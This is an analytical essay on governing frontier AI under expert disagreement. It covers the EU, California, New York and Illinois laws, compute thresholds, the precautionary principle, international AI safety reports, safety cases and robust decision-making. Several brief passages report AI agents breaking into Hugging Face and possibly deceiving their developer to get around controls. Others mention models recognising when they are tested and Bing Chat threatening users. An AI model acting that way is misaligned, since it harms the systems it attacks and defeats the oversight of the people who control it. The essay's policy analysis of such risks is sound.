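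A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The European Commission may also add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers wrote a rule for which developers have duties and a standard for how well those developers must perform them.

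Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants, turned out to be less predictable. They were due to apply on the same day in August, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them to December 2027. It also moved the requirements for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Companies that had prepared on time had spent their money more than a year early, while those that had ignored the deadline lost nothing. But the delay did apply to every company, unlike a favour to a single one.

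The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model.

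The law also defines catastrophic risk. A model poses such a risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

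Each developer must publish a plan and keep to it, but decides for itself which abilities are dangerous, what to do about them and whether to release the model anyway. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that an earlier version "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same thresholds and nearly the same list of topics for the framework. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it has occurred, even if the developer is still investigating. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has power to make rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

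The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, would add an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary written after legislators passed the bill on May 29, describes this as the first requirement of its kind. The auditor would need access to unredacted documents and could have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would judge whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its duties. One of those duties is to follow a framework that the developer wrote, so an auditor could approve a company that had closely followed a weak framework.

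| Law | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a list of duties, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Exceptions on both sides of the threshold, and whether tests and safeguards are good enough |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue, incident reports within 15 days | The developer's own danger thresholds, safeguards and decision to release |
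| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds, reports within 72 hours, penalties of up to $1 million and then $3 million | The same, and what further information the state office requires |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds, reports within 72 hours, a yearly audit, the same penalties as New York | The same, and what counts as substantial compliance |

These laws treat developers equally only in a limited sense. Two large companies must both publish a framework, but one may promise to stop work when a model reaches a certain ability while the other promises only to hold a meeting. New York and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the company that promised more has more ways to break the law. A cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. Publication partly counters this pressure, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks.

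The American laws therefore set a minimum standard for disclosure more than for safety. Such a standard is still useful, because California's legislators found that voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient across developers, and because a company no longer has to fear being the only one to publish bad news. But the fines look small compared with the gains from an early release. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 80 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

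Companies also pressure the people who write the rules. New York's bill originally included a test based on training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version follows California's definition. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the governor approved weaker duties than legislators had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. In Illinois, The X Radio, a local news outlet, reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, and that the effective date moved from 2027 to 2028.

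Companies would still press for concessions on a rule, but mostly while it was being drafted, and anyone could compare the public text with earlier drafts. A panel would face pressure from the same companies at every release. The disadvantage of a rule is that a concession won during drafting benefits every developer for years, whereas a weak ruling on one model affects only that model.

Lawmakers can avoid some of the work Kaplow associates with writing rules by copying another state's law. California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and New York and Illinois adopted its definitions almost word for word. A developer can now learn one set of terms for three states. But if California chose a bad definition, the other two states have it too.

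California's definition of a critical safety incident may be an example. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It counts harm from a catastrophic risk only on the scale of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. The break-in could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but lawyers could argue about that for a long time. The parts of the definition that are easiest to apply would not have covered one of the most informative AI incidents of the year.

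### The precautionary principle

None of these laws makes a developer prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. A stricter universal rule would, and the precautionary principle in environmental policy is a well-known model for one. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This removes one excuse for inaction but does not require any particular action. A stronger version, agreed by scientists and campaigners at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

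The strong version is attractive when experts disagree, because it settles what a government should do in the meantime. It would have restricted CFCs soon after the first warning in 1974, eleven years before anyone published measurements of the ozone hole. It would also have stopped work on recombinant DNA, possibly for a very long time, because biologists could show that their bacteria were safe only by experimenting with them. AI developers would have a similar problem, because even hundreds of harmless answers are almost no evidence about a rare harm.

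The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. A government that blocks a nuclear plant may get more pollution from coal, and one that delays a new drug may lose patients whom the drug would have saved. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both the plant and the decision to block it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on the dangers that come most easily to mind. Someone who pictures an AI system out of control will see precaution as a reason to stop, while someone who pictures a child with an incurable disease will see it as a reason to hurry.

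This objection is decisive against a principle that covers any serious harm, however unlikely, and defenders have responded by narrowing the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum they can be sure of, and the options they reject could have outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise any imagined threat could justify a ban.

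An AI catastrophe clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Human extinction is an outcome nobody could accept, although experts disagree about whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is harder to assess. A healthy person in a rich country may care little whether better medicines arrive in five years or ten, but a dying patient cares very much. Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's objection, but people have to settle much of their disagreement about AI before they know whether his version applies.

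Daniel Steel (2015) replies differently in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He requires consistency: a version of the principle must not condemn the precaution it recommends. Suppose a government decides to act against any technology that has a plausible way of killing a tenth of humanity. If it then delays a powerful AI model for a year, it should ask whether the delay could plausibly kill as many people. It probably could not, so the principle allows the delay. Someone could object that a hostile state would build the model first and use it to start a war, but they would have to explain how this would happen.

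The consistency test works because the government applies the same threshold of harm and the same standard of evidence to the technology and to the precaution, but it still has to choose that threshold and standard. If the threshold is a thousand deaths, a year's delay to a model that speeds up medical research might well fail the test. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, so he and his critics are closer than summaries of his objection usually suggest. They mostly disagree about how much people should give up to avoid the worst outcome.

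A legislature could use such a principle to decide which models need permission before release, but not to decide each application. Someone would still have to judge whether each model could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

Critics of universal rules argue that such rules lock in what lawmakers knew when they wrote them. The clearest example is the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which appeared in a US executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the figure. It predates the release of "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by computing for longer each time someone asks a question. The state laws count the computing used for training and later modifications, but not the computing used to answer questions.

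A Chinese model showed the difficulty before any of the three legislatures acted. Researchers often estimate training computing as six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, multiplied by the number of text fragments in its training data. The company DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for its V3 model:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3 with relatively little extra training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best available reasoning model on several math and programming tests. The European Commission could designate a model like R1 individually, but the three states' laws, as written, give them no such power.

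Better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when California's law took effect would take only an eighth as many by January 2028, when the Illinois audits are due to begin. Across the full range, it would take between a third and a twenty-eighth as many. Developers could then train equally capable models well below the threshold.

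The threshold also covers models that no longer deserve special attention. When European negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, very few models had passed it, and GPT-4 was thought to be one of them. GPT-4 now looks weak compared with current systems, but a similar model trained with the same amount of computing would still be presumed to pose systemic risk.

A mistake of this second kind does fairly little harm, because a developer above the threshold has to test and report, not close down. Missing a dangerous model could do far more. Lawmakers who cannot get the threshold exactly right therefore have reason to set it too low, though small companies would then have more paperwork. The revenue test protects such companies, but it also means that a developer with revenue of $490 million and a very capable model need not publish a framework in any of the three states.

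California's legislators expected some of this. They wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and need new legislation. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that the framework needs updating every year. The European Commission can change its threshold without passing a new act. A panel that judged each model individually would have no threshold to update, but its members could be just as wrong about which abilities are dangerous, and there would be no written rule to correct.

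Some parts of these laws should last much longer than the numbers in them. A duty to report accidents, for example, doesn't depend on how a developer trained its model. If every developer must report the same kinds of incident in the same form, experts can also compare companies and count how often something goes wrong, which separate inquiries don't allow. The theorems on merging opinions assume that people see the same observations, but outside experts on AI often don't.

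However, the laws do not make those observations public. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2028 its office will publish only anonymised and aggregated information. California and Illinois also keep individual reports confidential. Companies have legitimate secrets, and some details would help attackers. But officials may learn a lot from the common reporting rule while independent experts continue to argue with little more evidence than before.

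## Deciding while experts still disagree

Officials need scientific advice whether they judge one AI model at a time or write a rule for all of them. Advisers who disagree can either write down who disagrees about what or look for a single text they will all sign. A single text is easier to act on, but the advisers may have agreed on it by leaving out the outcomes that divided them.

### How the IPCC grades its findings

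The IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments, has dealt with this problem for decades. Government delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Since 2010 the IPCC has rated the evidence for its main findings as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It uses both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings, so "very likely" means at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

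Separate scales for evidence and agreement help because experts can agree when they have little evidence and disagree when they have plenty. In 1984 most ozone experts expected a small loss, although they had few observations to support this. An author using the IPCC's scales would have had to write "limited evidence, high agreement", which might have made officials more careful. But authors can write "medium confidence" both when experts agree on the basis of little evidence and when they disagree despite having plenty. Someone who reads only that phrase will not know whether to pay for more data or to ask the experts why they read the same data differently.

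The search for agreement can also hide extreme outcomes. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18–59 cm by the end of the century. It left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because it had no agreed way to quantify them. The IPCC warned that larger rises were possible, but anyone who read only the range would have missed the warning. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues (2007) objected in *The Limits of Consensus* that policymakers needed to hear about the possibilities that a consensus leaves out.

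In 2021 the IPCC found a reasonable solution. It gave a likely sea-level rise of about 0.6–1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that nearly 2 metres could not be ruled out because of the ice sheets. Readers got both the range most experts would accept and the outcome some of them feared. This approach is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because there is no central range that most experts would accept.

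### Two international reports on AI

In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a similar report on AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), 75 experts explained that a consensus was "still being forged", so in many cases they gave no confident view. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 96 experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions", some of them major.

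More than 30 people wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it, as did companies and civil society groups, but the writers kept control of the content. The contributors could hardly have all endorsed a single probability of AI catastrophe. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, thinks such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, while Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has put the risk at 10–20%.

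The writers conclude that progress until 2030 could slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but a minister can't tell whether the experts are evenly split or only one in twenty expects the acceleration. The contributors could show how their views divide by answering a fixed set of questions anonymously and publishing the spread of their answers.

The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

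A second body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now covers much of the same ground. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2 (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). The United States, home to many of the leading developers, voted against. The panel has to document disagreements as well as consensus, and may not tell governments what to do (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It published a preliminary report in July, which its members endorse only as a "broad consensus". No member has to agree with every point, and the report does not list who objected to which.

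The panel records disagreement best where it discusses the economy. It lists ten-year forecasts of AI's effect ranging from under 1% on productivity to 5–7% on output, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold. It also cites a survey in which most of the experts' disagreement remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress. A minister can conclude that better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle the economic argument. The same may be true of the argument about catastrophe, because assuming rapid progress hardly changed the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel.

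The panel can also work quickly. On 21 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it released a brief on the incident. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), explains that the brief separates what happened from what more capable agents might do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or treat its own uncertainty as a sign of safety, which is a good approach to a danger with few precedents.

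Its members differ in tone, however. The press release warns that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that panel member Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said the same day that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

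Officials shouldn't count the two reports as independent opinions, because Bengio leads both, at least two other scientists contributed to both, and the UN panel cites the other report when it describes the evidence dilemma. Officials should also separate the panel's findings from the conclusions politicians draw from them. At the launch in July, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This was his own judgement about a dilemma in which acting early and waiting both carry risks.

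### Acute and chronic crises

How much disagreement advisers should show may depend on how urgent the decision is. Bogner (2022), in *What Expertise Does Politics Need in Times of Crisis?*, draws this lesson from the COVID-19 pandemic.

In early 2020, after seeing alarming pictures from hospitals in northern Italy, people broadly agreed that saving lives came first. Governments relied mainly on doctors and virologists, and the premier of Bavaria declared the "primacy of medicine". Bogner considers this legitimate in an acute crisis, because there is no time for a long debate and people share a goal.

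By early summer the crisis had become chronic. Virologists favoured lockdowns that economists opposed, and education researchers wanted schools open while medical researchers warned that young people were contagious too. Each discipline framed the problem in its own way. Bogner proposes an advisory body with two chambers for this stage. A task force of specialists would handle urgent questions, while a larger chamber drawn from many disciplines would debate strategy and values with help from citizens. He wants experts to disagree in one place, where they have to answer each other and everyone can see that the final choice belongs to politicians.

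His argument about chronic crises is stronger than his argument about acute ones. In an acute crisis, experts from a single discipline can give clear advice and still be wrong. The World Health Organization, for example, did not recommend that governments encourage the general public to wear masks until June 2020.

AI also raises both acute and chronic problems. Stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face was an acute problem that security engineers could handle without economists. Whether to slow AI development is a chronic dispute about facts and values. But an expert who expects a disaster within six months considers that question acute too, so experts also disagree about which kind of problem it is. A government could, for example, let a small technical group order restrictions for 30 days and require a broader body to approve anything longer.

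### How much evidence should come before a rule?

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar statements from politicians, investors and academics. Martin Casado, an investor, wanted to know what danger AI adds to existing computer systems before anyone wrote new rules. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

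Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies control much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies, which their article did not disclose. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also demanded more proof to delay regulation.

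The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong in this case, since some who make it, such as Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are critical of AI companies' claims. Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing two kinds of rule. **Substantive** rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. **Process** rules govern how developers go about it, much as a regulator might require a nutrition label. If officials know little about a risk, they may have reason to postpone a ban, but they also have reason to hurry with a process rule, because they will learn more about the risk from it.

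Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case against early restrictions. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They particularly oppose policies that would let only a few organisations build powerful models, arguing that these would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks that people could launch with or without AI.

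But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect better evidence, including reports of how AI fails. The two sides therefore agree on many process rules and disagree mainly about restrictions. Newsom's decisions fit this pattern. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report safety information.

Process rules have limits that Casper and colleagues underrate. A three-month outside assessment before release has much the same effect on a developer as a three-month ban. Developers can also avoid creating evidence, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about the danger of writing hazards down. They hope to counter this by requiring such documents and letting courts compare them. Even then, tests reveal little about rare harms, so a government could adopt every process rule on their list and still lack evidence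 about catastrophe.

The government would then have to consider which mistake it could undo. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty and can usually lift a delay. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have copied them. A government could therefore reasonably require less proof of danger to delay the publication of weights than to restrict a service that the developer can switch off.

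### Rules that expect revision

Legislators can also reduce the drawbacks of acting early by deciding in advance who will reconsider a rule and when, without claiming to know what the rule should finally require.

| Design | Who revises | What triggers a revision | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol | The member countries, advised by expert panels | A scientific review at least every four years | Exemptions, cheating, or reviews that come too late |
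| A company's capability threshold | The company | Its own test results | The tests miss the ability, or the company changes its promise |
| Safety case, a written argument that a system is safe | The developer, with a regulator's approval | A major change or new evidence | The writers assume what they have to prove |
| Sunset clause, which gives a law an end date | The legislature | The date | The law lapses by default or continues out of habit |

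The **Montreal Protocol** of 1987 originally required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But it also required members to review the evidence at least every four years from 1990, using reports from panels on ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and costs. Members can then adjust the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries.

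An adjustment binds every member, even those that voted against it, and takes effect about six months after formal notification. No parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 the members changed the target for industrialised countries to a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

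Countries that belong to the treaty can still weaken it. The United States obtained large exemptions to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide, after the 2005 phase-out date. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists detected the rise because they could sample the air without anyone's permission.

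Nobody can detect dangerous AI by sampling the air, and AI researchers have no common unit like the one chemists used to compare substances by how much ozone each destroys. Four years between reviews would also be too long. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. An AI treaty could borrow the binding majority vote, but it would need yearly reviews and inspectors with access to the companies.

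**Capability thresholds** tie a duty to a test result instead of a date. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached dangerous abilities before it had adequate safeguards. People who disagree about how likely models are to reach a threshold can still support such a promise, provided they trust the test. Suppose a pause would cost $100 million. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance that a model will ever reach the threshold expects the promise to cost $2 million on average. A worried expert who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $60 million, but thinks the money would be well spent.

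Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a document of this kind in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers set the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside checks. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so tests might miss a dangerous ability that should trigger the promise.

Anthropic's promise failed for a different reason. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy to drop the pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without anyone else's consent, which is the usual weakness of a voluntary pause.

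A public body could take over responsibility for the threshold. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on 21 September Guterres drew attention to a call for an international institution that could verify standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would probably agree more readily to a meeting than to an automatic pause. But like a case-by-case panel, they would need a default to apply until they reached a decision.

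A **safety case** puts the burden of argument on the developer. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to show, with evidence, why its installation is safe enough, and revise the argument when it makes an important change.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. These arguments are useful when experts disagree, because critics have to say which step they reject. For example, a sceptic and a worried expert might both accept that a model has failed every test of hacking, and disagree only about whether it was trying to pass.

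But the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the main dangers. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. A regulator needs enough expertise to find the flaws in an argument like this, and few governments have that expertise in AI.

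**Sunset clauses** require the least expertise. The law ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so a rule based on outdated science can't stay in force just because legislators neglect it. But a useful rule also ends if they fail to renew it. New evidence had little influence on two such decisions by the US Congress. In 2004 Congress let a ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire while researchers were still unsure of its effect. In 2020, during a political dispute, it let several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lapse after renewing them repeatedly.

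A sunset clause in an AI law would help developers who want no rule, because they would only have to prevent a vote to renew it. California chose a milder version in SB 53. From 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, but the law stays in force if the legislature ignores the advice.

### Choosing a policy neither expert finds disastrous

Even after all these procedures, officials still have to choose a policy today. The usual method is to settle on a probability and then pick the policy with the best expected result. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposes **robust decision-making** for cases where people cannot agree on the probability. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them.

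In a hypothetical example, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and a worried expert puts it at 30%. Both count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. Safeguards bring a loss of 10 but halve the chance of catastrophe, while a ban removes the danger but gives up benefits worth 100. An expert's regret over a policy is how much worse they expect it to be than the policy they consider best.

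| Policy | Expected loss, sceptic | Expected loss, worried expert | Larger of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 10 | 300 | 200 |
| Safeguards | 15 | 160 | 60 |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The sceptic would prefer no restrictions and the worried expert would prefer a ban. Safeguards are neither expert's first choice, but they have the smallest maximum regret, at 5 by the sceptic's estimate and 60 by the worried expert's. Officials can therefore choose them without deciding which expert is right. This holds as long as safeguards prevent more than 40% of catastrophes. Safeguards also have the lowest expected loss for any single probability of catastrophe between 2% and 18%.

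Officials still need judgement to use this method. If they added a third expert who put the risk at 99%, that expert would regret the safeguards by 405, and the ban would become the robust choice. An expert who knew this could exaggerate the risk to get a ban, so officials have to decide whose views to include in the table. The value they place on a catastrophe matters even more. If they counted human extinction as a loss of 100,000, even the sceptic would prefer the ban.

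In practice, there may also be no compromise that works tolerably well whichever experts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting who can build powerful models might help if AI is about to escape human control, but would cause harm by concentrating power if it is not. When every policy would fail badly if some expert were right, analysts look for the reason and redesign the policies.

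In the example, officials could add warning tests to the safeguards. Suppose the tests catch half of the catastrophes that the safeguards would miss, early enough to stop development, and raise a false alarm in 5% of all other cases. Suppose also that stopping development causes the same loss as a ban. The worried expert's expected loss then falls from 160 to about 97, slightly less than under a ban, while the sceptic's rises only from 15 to about 18. But if the developer could ignore the alarm, the worried expert's expected loss would return to 160, giving that expert good reason to insist on the ban.
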